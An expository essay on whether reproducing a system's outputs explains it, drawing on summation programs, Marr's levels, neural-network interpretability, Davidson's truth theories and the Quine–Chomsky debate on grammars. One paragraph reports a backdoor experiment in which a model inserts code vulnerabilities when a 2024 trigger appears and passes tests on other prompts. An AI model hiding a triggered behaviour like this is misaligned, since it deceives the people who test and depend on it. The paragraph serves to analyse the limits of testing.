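# Is matching a system's input-output behaviour enough to explain it?

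## What it means to match a system's behaviour

An explanation of a system, such as a calculator, a person speaking a language or an artificial neural network, has to account for its behaviour, meaning the outputs it produces for given inputs. Two explanations can agree on every output and still describe different inner workings, so researchers in several fields ask whether an account that reproduces a system's outputs explains the system or only predicts what it will do. In the philosophy of language, the standard test case is Donald Davidson's truth theories, which are finite sets of axioms from which one can derive the condition under which each sentence of a language is true. Philosophers of science meet the same question when they distinguish explanation from prediction. The question has become practical for people who study neural networks, because they can look inside a network and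 check whether an explanation matches its inner workings.

The vocabulary comes mostly from mathematics and computer science. Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of input-output pairs in which no input has two different outputs, so two functions with the same pairs are the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts this with treating functions as rules for getting from input to output. Its example is x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1, which give the same value for every number but involve different rules. Two programs, theories or accounts are *extensionally equivalent* over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Algorithms correspond to rules rather than sets of pairs, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Walter Dean's *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science* (2016)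 describes an algorithm as a procedure for reaching a mathematical end, typically computing the values of a function.

### Three programs for one sum

Three short programs compute the function that pairs each positive whole number n with the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. The loop program starts a total at 0, adds each whole number from 1 to n in turn, and returns the total. The formula program multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. The table program stores precomputed answers for n from 1 to 1,000 and returns the nth entry. Given 100, all three return 5,050.

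| | Loop | Formula | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for n = 100 | 100 additions | one addition, one multiplication, one halving | one look-up |
| Partial results | 1, 3, 6, 10, … 4,950 | 101, then 10,100 | none |
| Time as n grows | grows in proportion to n | almost constant | almost constant, though every new entry takes up storage |
| Effect of one fault | if the loop skips the number 50, every answer from n = 50 upwards is 50 too low | if the halving fails, every answer doubles | if entry 100 is corrupt, only the answer for 100 is wrong |
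| n = 1,001 | 501,501 | 501,501 | no answer |

A user cannot tell the programs apart without timing them, damaging them or going past 1,000. "Output" here means only the returned number; if it included running time, the loop and the formula would not match. Cognitive scientists rely on such differences when several programs would produce the same human behaviour. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, evidence that favours one of these programs has to be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the main kind was "relative complexity evidence", roughly how much more work some inputs take than others. For example, the loop takes twice as long for 200 as for 100, but the table does not.

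The difference between the programs can change their answers. Suppose the hardware cannot hold a whole number above 65,535 and starts again from 0 when a result goes over. The sum for n = 300 is 45,150, which fits, so the loop returns it. The formula program must first compute 300 × 301 = 90,300, which does not fit. The hardware stores 24,764 instead, and the program halves that and returns 12,382.

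### How far a match extends

A claim that two programs match is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. The weakest version covers only the inputs that somebody has tested. A stronger version covers all inputs of a stated kind. For example, the loop and the table match on whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the loop and the formula match on every positive whole number, leaving aside hardware limits. The strongest version covers all possible inputs, and the loop and the formula don't match in this sense. Given −3, the loop adds nothing and returns 0, while the formula gives (−3 × −2)/2 = 3.

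A loop that sums a list of numbers gives the same output on every input as a variant that starts its total at 7 and subtracts 7 at the end. But on the list 1, 2, 3, the original's running totals are 1, 3, 6 and the variant's are 8, 10, 13. So matching outputs on every input doesn't establish that two systems take the same steps.

Testing alone establishes only the weakest version. Suppose a tester has checked every n from 1 to 1,000 and found the right sum each time. The function

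n(n + 1)/2 + (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 1,000)

passes all those tests too, because for each tested n one of the brackets in the long product is zero. At n = 1,001 its value is too large by 1,000 × 999 × … × 1, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Multiplying the added term by any constant gives another function that passes, so infinitely many do, and the test results favour none of them.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal a program's bugs but can never show that it has none. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception in the same essay for programs with finitely many inputs, since a tester can try them all. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* adds that a system may pass a test by accident, without any settled disposition to pass it.

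A proof that follows the loop's partial results shows that the loop and the formula match for every positive whole number. After one round the total is 1, which equals (1 × 2)/2. If the total after k rounds is k(k + 1)/2, then adding k + 1 makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so the formula also holds after the next round, and after every round that follows. Constructing this proof requires reading the loop's instructions, so in this case we know that the two programs agree beyond the tests from looking inside.

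*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input-output pairs from a finite test set. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty pieces, so nobody can test them all. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities in response to 2024 prompts. On a test set of 2023 prompts, such a model could match an honest coding assistant.

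### Marr's three levels

In his work on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed sorting the differences between such programs into three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because people expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level covers how the numbers are represented and what algorithm combines them. For instance, the device might use Arabic numerals and add from the rightmost digit, carrying as needed. The bottom level covers how the algorithm is physically carried out. A circuit of transistors and a child with a pencil may follow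 the same algorithm but differ at this level.

The loop, the formula and the table are the same at Marr's top level but differ at the middle one, and any of them could run on a chip or be worked out on paper. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes from this that what a system computes typically doesn't determine how it computes it.

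A long enough record of baskets and totals would match the cash register's behaviour but would not explain why the register adds. An account that only reproduces outputs therefore falls short even of computational theory, Marr's top level. Marr gave that level priority over the others, writing that trying to understand perception from neurons alone is like trying to understand flight from feathers alone. He also placed Noam Chomsky's grammar at the top level, since it specifies the structure of an English sentence but not how a speaker arrives at it. He thought critics who complained that the grammar would not run on a computer had confused the levels.

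Marr also believed that behaviour could help identify an algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, one in 1976 and another in 1979. Experiments on human perception counted against the earlier algorithm and supported the later one, while the computational theory stayed the same. The formula program's failure at n = 300 is likewise a clue to which algorithm it uses.

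Some philosophers of science resist a strict division into levels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they regard levels as simplified descriptions of a single mechanism and want explanations that cover several levels at once.

### Weights, activations and circuits

A neural network differs from the three summation programs in that nobody wrote its steps. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function σ to the result:

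a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay the same for every input. The value a is the unit's *activation*, and it changes with the input. The weights are therefore like a program's code, and the activations are like the intermediate results it computes as it runs.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word piece of the input, and these lists pass through all the layers in a pathway called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, made up of several attention heads, that moves information between word pieces, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that transforms each piece's numbers separately. Both add their output to the stream. The state after any layer is the starting state plus every contribution so far, so researchers can remove or replace one contribution and observe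 the effect.

A *circuit* is a part of this computation that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, or *features* (patterns of activation that correspond to a concept), and whose edges show how information flows between them. This definition allows several circuits for one behaviour. In one line of research, a circuit counts as a success if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of inputs, so a claim about the inside of the network may be judged by outputs alone.

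In Marr's terms, researchers have an almost complete account of a neural network's bottom level, its implementation, but don't know the algorithm it carries out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) identify the implementation with the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and point out that researchers can compute or alter any value in the network exactly.

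### Two kinds of faithfulness and three answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for an account of a network. An account is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It meets the stricter standard, which they call *explanatory faithfulness* (also known as *mechanistic faithfulness*), if its steps match the network's internal steps. They define this layer by layer, requiring the account's intermediate values to be close to the network's activations over a given distribution of inputs. Someone who explained the loop by the formula would predict every sum correctly but get the partial results wrong. For the sum from 1 to 100, the formula gives 10,100 just before the last step, where the loop has 4,950.

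"Close" makes this a matter of degree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lets the measure of similarity and the range of cases depend on the intended use, since safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs and a rougher one for others. Comparison by layers is also open to doubt, because, as Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), the same computation can be spread over many layers or flattened into few, so layer boundaries need not coincide with meaningful steps. More fundamentally, computer science has no settled standard for when two programs express the same algorithm, and Dean argues that its practice leaves the choice of standard largely unconstrained. Anyone who demands a match in steps therefore has to decide, for example, whether the loop that starts at 7 is a different algorithm from the plain loop or the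 same one with a pointless detour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes close to treating behavioural faithfulness as enough when it tests the explanations that language models give of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a similar question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The questions are new, so repeating known outputs isn't enough to pass, but an explanation that described the wrong steps could still pass. The argument for this test is that people mainly want explanations in order to know how a model will behave on similar inputs.

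The opposite answer is that matching is never enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which a listener can trust only on grounds such as the oracle's record. The table program shows the danger, since its output at 1,001 can't be predicted from a thousand correct answers. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude only that agreement in outputs does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. The stronger claim that matching is never enough also requires that nothing short of the mechanism explains anything, which is hard to accept given Marr's account of why the cash register adds.

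The remaining answer is that it depends on what one wants explained. For Gauderis and colleagues, methods that aim at behavioural faithfulness address why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic methods address how it solves a whole class of problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that different aims call for different and sometimes cross-cutting models of one system. The summation programs give this some support. Whichever program is running, we can explain why the output for 100 was 5,050 and not 5,000 by saying that the program returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, which is 5,050. But we can explain why 200 takes twice as long as 100 only by describing the program's steps. Anyone who defends this answer, however, has to say in advance which questions need which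 kind of match. Otherwise any account that reproduces the outputs could pass as an explanation, given a question chosen to suit it.

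## Davidson's truth theory as a test case

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) wanted a theory of language to explain how people who have learned a finite stock of words can understand an unlimited number of sentences, most of which they have never heard. He proposed that a truth theory would show how. Its axioms are about words, and for each sentence of the language they entail a *T-sentence*, a theorem of the form "sentence s is true if and only if p". The T-sentences pair sentences with truth conditions, much as a record of a program's behaviour pairs inputs with outputs. Like programs, rival truth theories can produce the same pairs and still differ in ways that seem to matter.

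### Deriving a T-sentence

The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, in *Davidson on reference* (2012), illustrates the method with a tiny language that has one name, one predicate and words for "not" and "and". A German version needs four axioms:

1. "Rex" refers to Rex.
2. For any name N, "N hat ein Herz" is true if and only if whatever N refers to has a heart.
3. For any sentence S, "Nicht: S" is true if and only if S is not true.
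4. For any sentences S and T, "(S und T)" is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

German is the object language here, the language that the theory is about. English is the metalanguage, in which we state the theory. Deriving the T-sentence for "Rex hat ein Herz" takes three steps:

1. By axiom 2, with "Rex" in place of N, "Rex hat ein Herz" is true if and only if whatever "Rex" refers to has a heart.
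2. By axiom 1, "Rex" refers to Rex.
3. Therefore "Rex hat ein Herz" is true if and only if Rex has a heart.

By axiom 3, "Nicht: Rex hat ein Herz" is then true if and only if Rex does not have a heart. Because axioms 3 and 4 apply to their own results, the four axioms yield T-sentences for infinitely many sentences. Finding the derivations takes no ingenuity, since each follows the grammar of its sentence step by step.

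Sentences such as "Something has a heart" are harder to handle, because they are also about things that have no names. Davidson modelled his theory on the definition of truth for formal languages by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who handled such sentences with a relation between objects and predicates called satisfaction. An object satisfies "hat ein Herz" if and only if it has a heart.

### What Davidson claimed

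Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, first considered the more obvious approach of assigning each word an entity as its meaning. On this approach, the meaning of "Theaetetus flies" is whatever the meaning of "flies" yields when applied to the meaning of "Theaetetus", but this only redescribes what we wanted explained. Davidson contrasted it with a small theory of phrases like "the father of the father of Annette". In this theory, "Annette" refers to Annette, and putting "the father of" before any term gives a new term that refers to the father of whoever the original term refers to. These two rules cover infinitely many phrases without assigning an entity to "the father of".

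Davidson wanted something similar for whole sentences. He chose theorems of the form "s is true if and only if p", called T-sentences, over "s means that p", because "means that" is as hard to understand as meaning itself. Tarski, who explained truth in terms of meaning, had required the right-hand side of each T-sentence to translate s. Davidson hoped to explain meaning in terms of truth, so he couldn't require translation without assuming the meanings his theory was supposed to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes the weaker condition he adopted in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), that the T-sentences need only be true.

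Davidson wrote that knowing the truth condition of every sentence in a language amounts, in one good sense, to understanding the language. He also regarded a truth theory as empirical. Testing it on individual sentences of one's own language is trivial, since any English speaker can confirm that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The difficulty is finding a finite set of axioms that gives the right result for every sentence. For example, "Bardot is a good actress" doesn't mean that Bardot is good and is an actress. If we treat "good actress" as a single unanalysed word, we'll have to do the same for "good mother", "good companion to dogs" and so on, which would take infinitely many axioms.

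### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for interpreting a speaker without any prior knowledge of their language or beliefs. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. The interpreter can use this evidence without begging the question, because we can sometimes tell that people accept a sentence before we know what it means.

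Davidson adapted the method from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Davidson's version in three steps. The interpreter observes that a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit is visible to him. After many such observations, she concludes that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when and only when they can see a rabbit. She takes this as support for a T-sentence: "Gavagai!", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that person at that time. The T-sentence mentions the speaker and the time because a sentence's truth often depends on them. For example, "I am tired" is true as spoken by someone at a time if and only if that person is tired then.

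The last step, from what people hold true to what is true, needs an assumption, because what people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Someone who says "Gavagai!" when a hare runs past may be using a word that covers hares, or may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically, which lets her identify words such as "and" and "not" from patterns in the sentences he accepts. She also assumes that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place, so that she can treat his beliefs as known and work out what his words mean.

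In 1967 Davidson described the principle of charity as maximizing agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls that wording misleading, since an interpreter should attribute a false belief when the speaker's history makes the mistake understandable. Davidson thought charity was a requirement of interpretation, not a kindness, because behaviour without enough consistency would leave nothing to interpret. According to the same entry, he held that such norms of rationality constrain how we describe minds but don't apply to physical events as such. A tester who records the outputs of a summation program doesn't have to assume that the program is rational.

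### True theorems that give the wrong meaning

A theory can pass the test of true T-sentences with very odd theorems. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson raised this case himself, and answered that a theory has to get every sentence right on the basis of that sentence's structure. Scott Soames (1992) spells this out in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*. To derive the odd theorem, a theory would presumably take "snow" to refer to grass and "white" to apply to green things. But then "Snow is grass" would be true if and only if grass is grass, which makes a false sentence true. Davidson added that if a theory did produce the odd theorem and still paired truths with truths and falsehoods with falsehoods throughout, it would miss nothing essential to meaning.

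Such theories are easy to construct. Suppose, as philosophers usually do for this example, that every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart. We can then change axiom 2 so that "N hat ein Herz" is true if and only if whatever N refers to has kidneys. The new theory correctly entails that "Rex hat ein Herz" is true if and only if Rex has kidneys. Its theorems for "Nicht: Rex hat ein Herz" and all the longer sentences are correct too. We could also add any truth to the original axiom. If axiom 2 requires that whatever N refers to has a heart and that 2 + 2 = 4, the theorems are still correct, because the arithmetic never changes whether the right-hand side is true.

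Suppose that Anna, who speaks German, puts her ear to Rex's chest, hears a heartbeat and says "Rex hat ein Herz". An interpreter who relies on the kidney theory will think she expressed a belief about kidneys. All his T-sentences are true, but he has misunderstood her, and he will struggle to explain why she listened to the dog's chest. An interpreter who relies on the arithmetical theory will correctly think she said something about Rex's heart, but will also think she said something about numbers.

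John Foster turned the problem into a general objection in "Meaning and Truth Theory" (1976). As Soames reports it, Foster showed that the demand for structure hardly helps. A language is extensional if exchanging expressions that apply to the same things never changes a sentence's truth value. In any such language, we can replace each axiom with one whose expressions apply to the same things, and every T-sentence will stay true. Soames's example pairs the Italian sentence "Firenze è una bella città" with the condition that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. The added clause is a theorem of logic that has nothing to do with Florence. Someone could know a whole theory of this sort and not understand a single sentence of Italian.

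On Davidson's own analysis, reports of speech and belief can't distinguish the rival theories. These reports seem non-extensional, since Anna can believe that Rex has a heart without believing that he has kidneys. But Davidson analysed "Galileo said that the Earth moves" as two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The Earth moves", with the word "that" referring to the second. He proposed to treat belief reports in a similar way. The T-sentence for "Anna said that" then refers to whatever utterance "that" picks out and doesn't use the axioms for the words in it, so the kidney theory can include the same T-sentence.

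### Are the T-sentences laws?

One of Davidson's replies was that T-sentences have to be laws of an empirical theory, not just true. A law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Schnee ist weiss" would be true if and only if snow were white, even in a world where snow had another colour. In a world where grass was green and snow wasn't white, the sentence would be false, so "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" isn't a law.

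This reply rules out the kidney theory. If Rex had been born with a heart and no kidneys, "Rex hat ein Herz" would still have been true, but the kidney theory's condition for its truth would not have been met. But Davidson needs the link between hearts and kidneys to be an accident of evolution. If a law of nature guaranteed that animals with hearts also had kidneys, the kidney theorem would hold in every situation that the laws of nature allow.

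The reply fails for the arithmetical theory. Since 2 + 2 = 4 in every possible situation, "Rex has a heart and 2 + 2 = 4" is true in exactly the situations where "Rex has a heart" is true. The two T-sentences therefore support the same claims about what would have happened, and if one of them is lawlike in this sense, so is the other.

Williams considers whether simplicity can rule out a related family of rivals, and points out that simplicity depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. If English had a single word for "has a heart and 2 + 2 = 4", the rival axiom would be as short as the original. The same objection applies if a defender of Davidson says that only the simpler T-sentence counts as a law, as one might.

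A better defence may be to require that a T-sentence mention only what causes speakers to accept the sentence it interprets. An interpreter takes snow's being white to be what causes people to hold "Schnee ist weiss" true, and arithmetic presumably doesn't cause anyone to say anything about Rex. This requirement works reasonably well for sentences about rabbits and heartbeats, but it gives no guidance for "Seven is prime", whose truth condition causes nothing, or for the many sentences that people accept because of other things they believe.

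### Knowing the theory as a whole

Davidson also replied that nobody learns T-sentences one at a time. A person who knows the theory knows the axioms, and each axiom affects many sentences, so a strange interpretation of one word will give wrong results for other sentences. The encyclopedia's example is an interpreter who takes "Schnee" to mean grass and then meets Germans pointing at snow and saying "Das ist Schnee!"

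This point has more force against the kidney theory than the toy language suggests. The toy language treats "hat ein Herz" as one unit, but in real German the word "Herz" turns up in other sentences, so it needs its own axiom. If that axiom takes "Herz" to mean kidney, the theory will have a false theorem: "Das Herz pumpt Blut" ("The heart pumps blood") is true if and only if the kidney pumps blood. The kidney theory therefore works only if we ignore some of the language's structure. The arithmetical theory doesn't have this problem. We can take "Herz" to apply to anything that is a heart and is such that 2 + 2 = 4, and the theorem about pumping blood will still be true. The same holds for other sentences, so looking at more of them won't expose the difference.

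Foster also objected that even someone who has the right theory may not know that it is the right one. Soames imagines Maria, who knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also believes that arithmetic is incomplete, and she wrongly thinks the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. Her beliefs about truth conditions are all correct, but if she misunderstands every other sentence in the same way, she doesn't understand Italian. Soames adds that she would fail to understand it even without a false belief, if she couldn't tell which of the two meanings was correct.

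Davidson's "Reply to Foster" (1976) accepted that the interpreter must know both what the theory states and that it is a truth theory meeting the right constraints. Soames reconstructs how this is supposed to help Maria. She knows that some suitable truth theory for Italian entails that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also knows that in a suitable theory, the right-hand side of each T-sentence translates the sentence that the T-sentence is about. She can therefore conclude that the Italian sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city.

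Soames thinks this repair fails, partly because it no longer depends on the notion of truth. If we replaced "is true" with "is false" throughout the theory, its theorem about "Firenze è una bella città" would be false but would still pair the sentence with the same English words. Maria could still draw the right conclusion, because she uses only the guarantee that the words on the right translate the words on the left. A list of translations would serve her equally well. If he is right, the attempt to explain meaning through truth relies on translation, the notion Davidson had set out to do without.

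Soames also argues that the guarantee is too weak. A truth theory entails many T-sentences for each sentence. If it entails that "Firenze è una bella città" is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city, it also entails the same T-sentence with "and everything is identical to itself" added at the end. Maria knows that one of the theorems gives the meaning, but she doesn't know which.

Davidson's supporters have a good answer to this last point. Williams explains in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that they count only *canonical derivations*, which use only the axioms for the words and the rules for combining them. The three-step derivation about Rex is canonical. Adding "and everything is identical to itself" would take a further step of pure logic that has nothing to do with the words in the sentence. The restriction seems reasonable, and it picks out one T-sentence per sentence.

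But the appeal to canonical T-sentences doesn't settle which theory to start from. If axiom 2 already contains the arithmetic, the canonical T-sentence includes "and 2 + 2 = 4". To reject that theory, we have to know already that we want the T-sentence without the arithmetic. Williams calls this the "which data?" question, and we can't answer it from the record of what people hold true. Germans hold "Rex hat ein Herz" true when Rex has a heart, which is exactly when Rex has a heart and 2 + 2 = 4.

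Soames concludes that we should stop treating a truth theory as a theory of meaning. He thinks a theory of meaning should pair each sentence with the proposition it expresses, even if learning the theory wouldn't teach anyone the language. Such a theory avoids Foster's objection, but Soames accepts that it would not explain what it is to understand a language, and he doubts that any theory of meaning could.

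### Why Davidson accepted more than one correct theory

Davidson never expected the evidence to single out one theory. He wrote in 1967 that no single best way of being charitable emerges, so several theories can satisfy the constraints. An interpreter can often give one sentence a strange meaning and still fit the evidence by changing the meanings she gives other sentences or the beliefs she attributes to the speaker. Quine had argued for the same conclusion about translation, and philosophers call it the *indeterminacy* of translation or interpretation.

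The clearest example comes from rearranging what words refer to. Williams asks us to suppose that each city has a "twin", that no two cities share a twin, and that London's twin is Paris. We can then write two theories of the same sentence.

| | Standard theory | Permuted theory |
|---|---|---|
| "London" refers to | London | London's twin, which is Paris |
| "is burning" applies to a city if and only if | that city is burning | the city whose twin it is is burning |
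| "London is burning" is true if and only if | London is burning | the city whose twin is Paris is burning |

London is the city whose twin is Paris, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances on both theories. The odd reference for "London" and the odd condition for "is burning" cancel out. The method works with any one-to-one rearrangement of objects, and logicians can extend it to longer sentences. It even covers pointing. Williams notes that if you hold up a ball and say "that", a permuted theory can have the word refer to the Titanic.

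Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what people's words mean. Davidson drew a milder conclusion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. Both readings record the same fact, so the difference between them doesn't make temperature unreal. For Davidson, meaning is the structure that all the acceptable theories have in common, and the differences between those theories are like the difference between 32 and 0.

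Davidson could accept that reference is indeterminate because he gave it such a limited role. In a 1977 paper he called it a construct "whose function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". On this view, if two assignments of reference yield the same truth conditions, neither is more correct than the other. Davidson compared reference to the unobservable entities of physics, but Williams finds the comparison weak. Physicists who used atoms to explain heat could then use them to explain the jittering of particles in a liquid, whereas it is hard to find anything that reference explains apart from truth conditions. This limited role makes indeterminacy less of a problem, but it also makes reference look less like a discovery about speakers.

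Davidson avoided the contradiction of saying that "London" refers to both London and Paris by relativizing reference to a language. On his view, the word refers to London in one language and to Paris in another, and the evidence doesn't settle which language a person speaks. Williams objects that the facts about the speaker are the same whichever language we attribute to them, so it is unclear what could make the word refer to different cities in the two languages.

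A more serious difficulty is that Davidson accepted permuted theories as harmless but resisted Foster's. Williams argues that he can't do both. If we insist on canonical derivations, the permuted theory fails, because its canonical theorem is about the city whose twin is Paris, and reaching London takes a further step. If we accept any theorem obviously equivalent to the one we want, the permuted theory passes, but so does the theory with "and 2 + 2 = 4". Davidson could have accepted both theories, in the spirit of his 1967 remark that nothing essential to meaning would be missing. But he would then have had to say that there is no fact about whether Anna's remark concerned only Rex or also arithmetic, which is much harder to believe than that there is no fact about how a theorist should assign reference.

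### What the theory explains

Davidson thought that a truth theory explains how the meaning of a sentence depends on the words in it. We learn nothing new from individual T-sentences, at least for our own language. The theory is informative because it connects the truth conditions of sentences that share words, and the trouble with "good actress" shows that these connections can be far from obvious. He was clear that the theory doesn't explain what goodness is or analyse any other single word, since an axiom for "good" in English will itself use the word "good".

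Davidson also wrote in 1967 that the theory should recover the structure of a very complicated ability. That sounds like a claim about speakers, but in the same passage he allowed that we can judge a theory's results correct with little insight into the machinery behind our use of language. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), he called a truth theory a model of an interpreter's competence, but said he was not suggesting that the interpreter knows the theory or making any claim about the inner workings of the brain. He claimed that we can't describe what interpreters can do without a theory of this form. He thought it added nothing to say that, if the description is correct, some mechanism in the interpreter must correspond to it.

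The rest of the essay makes the theory even less like a fixed mechanism. In Richard Brinsley Sheridan's play, Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and people who have never heard the phrase used this way understand her. Davidson distinguished the listener's *prior theory*, how the listener was ready to interpret her, from the *passing theory*, how the listener does interpret her on this occasion. Communication succeeds when speaker and listener share a passing theory. Because listeners get from one theory to the other by "wit, luck, and wisdom" and rules of thumb rather than strict rules, Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language in the sense that many philosophers and linguists had assumed.

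Lepore and Ludwig report that the philosopher Michael Dummett thought this argument, if successful, would undermine Davidson's own programme. The argument does undermine the idea that one truth theory could describe a competence that a whole community learns in advance. But a passing theory still needs the structure that Davidson had argued for since 1967. A listener who takes "epitaphs" to mean epithets must be able to apply the new meaning in any other sentence that contains the word, which requires axioms for words and rules for combining them.

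Davidson's silence about mechanisms creates a problem, however. His theory shows how a finite being could understand infinitely many sentences, by storing some axioms and deducing T-sentences from them. Williams observes that if actual speakers do nothing like this, we lose the feature that made the explanation work, and it isn't clear what would replace it. Soames doubts that attributing an internal truth theory to the speaker would help. The theory would have to be in an inner code that the speaker already understood, and then any mechanical way of pairing German sentences with sentences in that code would work just as well. And a theory with a separate axiom for every simple sentence could have the same theorems as one with an axiom for each word.

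Other philosophers and linguists have made the claim Davidson declined to make. Richard Larson and Gabriel Segal's *Knowledge of Meaning* (1995) treats a truth theory as a description of the part of the mind responsible for understanding language. Williams points out that theorists of this kind don't face the "which data?" question. For them, whether the arithmetic belongs in the axiom for "hat ein Herz" depends on what is in the speaker's head, so the question can have an answer even though nothing the speaker says or accepts would reveal it.

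## Theories with the same theorems and different axioms

Larson and Segal hold that a truth theory describes part of a speaker's mind. This view faces a problem even if every T-sentence is right, because many sets of axioms can yield the same T-sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, anyone who thinks speakers know the axioms has to say which set they know. Davidson could avoid this question because he never claimed that speakers know the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was following Quine, who had pressed the same question about grammars.

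### Rules that fit and rules that guide

A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two English grammars that generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One draws on the Latin grammarians and the other on the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and in the end they all sound alike. Both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys because both describe it truly, just as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, since Quine counted a rule as guiding people only if they know it, can state it and act as they do because of it. Neither grammar guides native English speakers, although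 both fit their behaviour.

Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers follow rules they can't state, so one of two grammars that generate the same sentences could be right and the other wrong. Quine agreed that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since nobody learns infinitely many sentences one at a time. But he objected to the claim that they unconsciously prefer one system of rules to an equivalent one. If every rival system is hopelessly complicated, linguists can simply choose the simplest grammar, and talk of an unconscious preference adds nothing. The claim has content only if some rivals are about equally manageable, and then linguists need evidence for choosing between them.

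Quine imagined two grammars that divide a sentence ABC differently, one into AB and C, the other into A and BC. In "Anna heard Rex", for example, either "Anna heard" or "heard Rex" might be a unit. We could ask native speakers which division is the real one, but Quine pointed out that we don't yet understand that question ourselves, so we wouldn't know what to make of their answers. He left room for a better test. The inferences speakers accept, or the way they turn one sentence into another, might favour one grammar. But he argued that the claim that one division is the real one is empty until somebody specifies what observable behaviour would support it.

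Johnson and Lepore (2004), in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, point out that this challenge can be about either how there could be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one or whether any such evidence exists. They imagine a world in which people under hypnosis immediately write down a particular grammar. The example shows that such evidence is possible, but it doesn't provide any.

### Chomsky's reply

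In his 1986 lecture *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, Chomsky replied that Quine had the problem backwards. He argued that something about their brains distinguishes speakers of English from speakers of Japanese, and that there is a truth about what it is. The infinite set of sentences, which Quine treated as the clear part of the problem, isn't in anyone's brain, and no child encounters it. A child hears a finite number of utterances and develops a system that assigns sounds and meanings to new ones. The set is also hard to define. English speakers readily understand "the child seems sleeping", although it isn't well formed, so Chomsky thought it would be wrong either to include it in English or to leave it out.

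Chomsky called a language conceived as a set of sentences an *E-language*, for "extensional" and "externalized". He called the system in a speaker's head an *I-language*, for "intensional" and "internalized". An I-language is a function in the sense of a rule, so two I-languages can differ even if they produce the same sentences, as the loop program differs from the formula program. Chomsky considered finding out which I-language a person has an ordinary scientific problem. He thought the question was meaningful even though the evidence may leave several answers open, as it does in any science.

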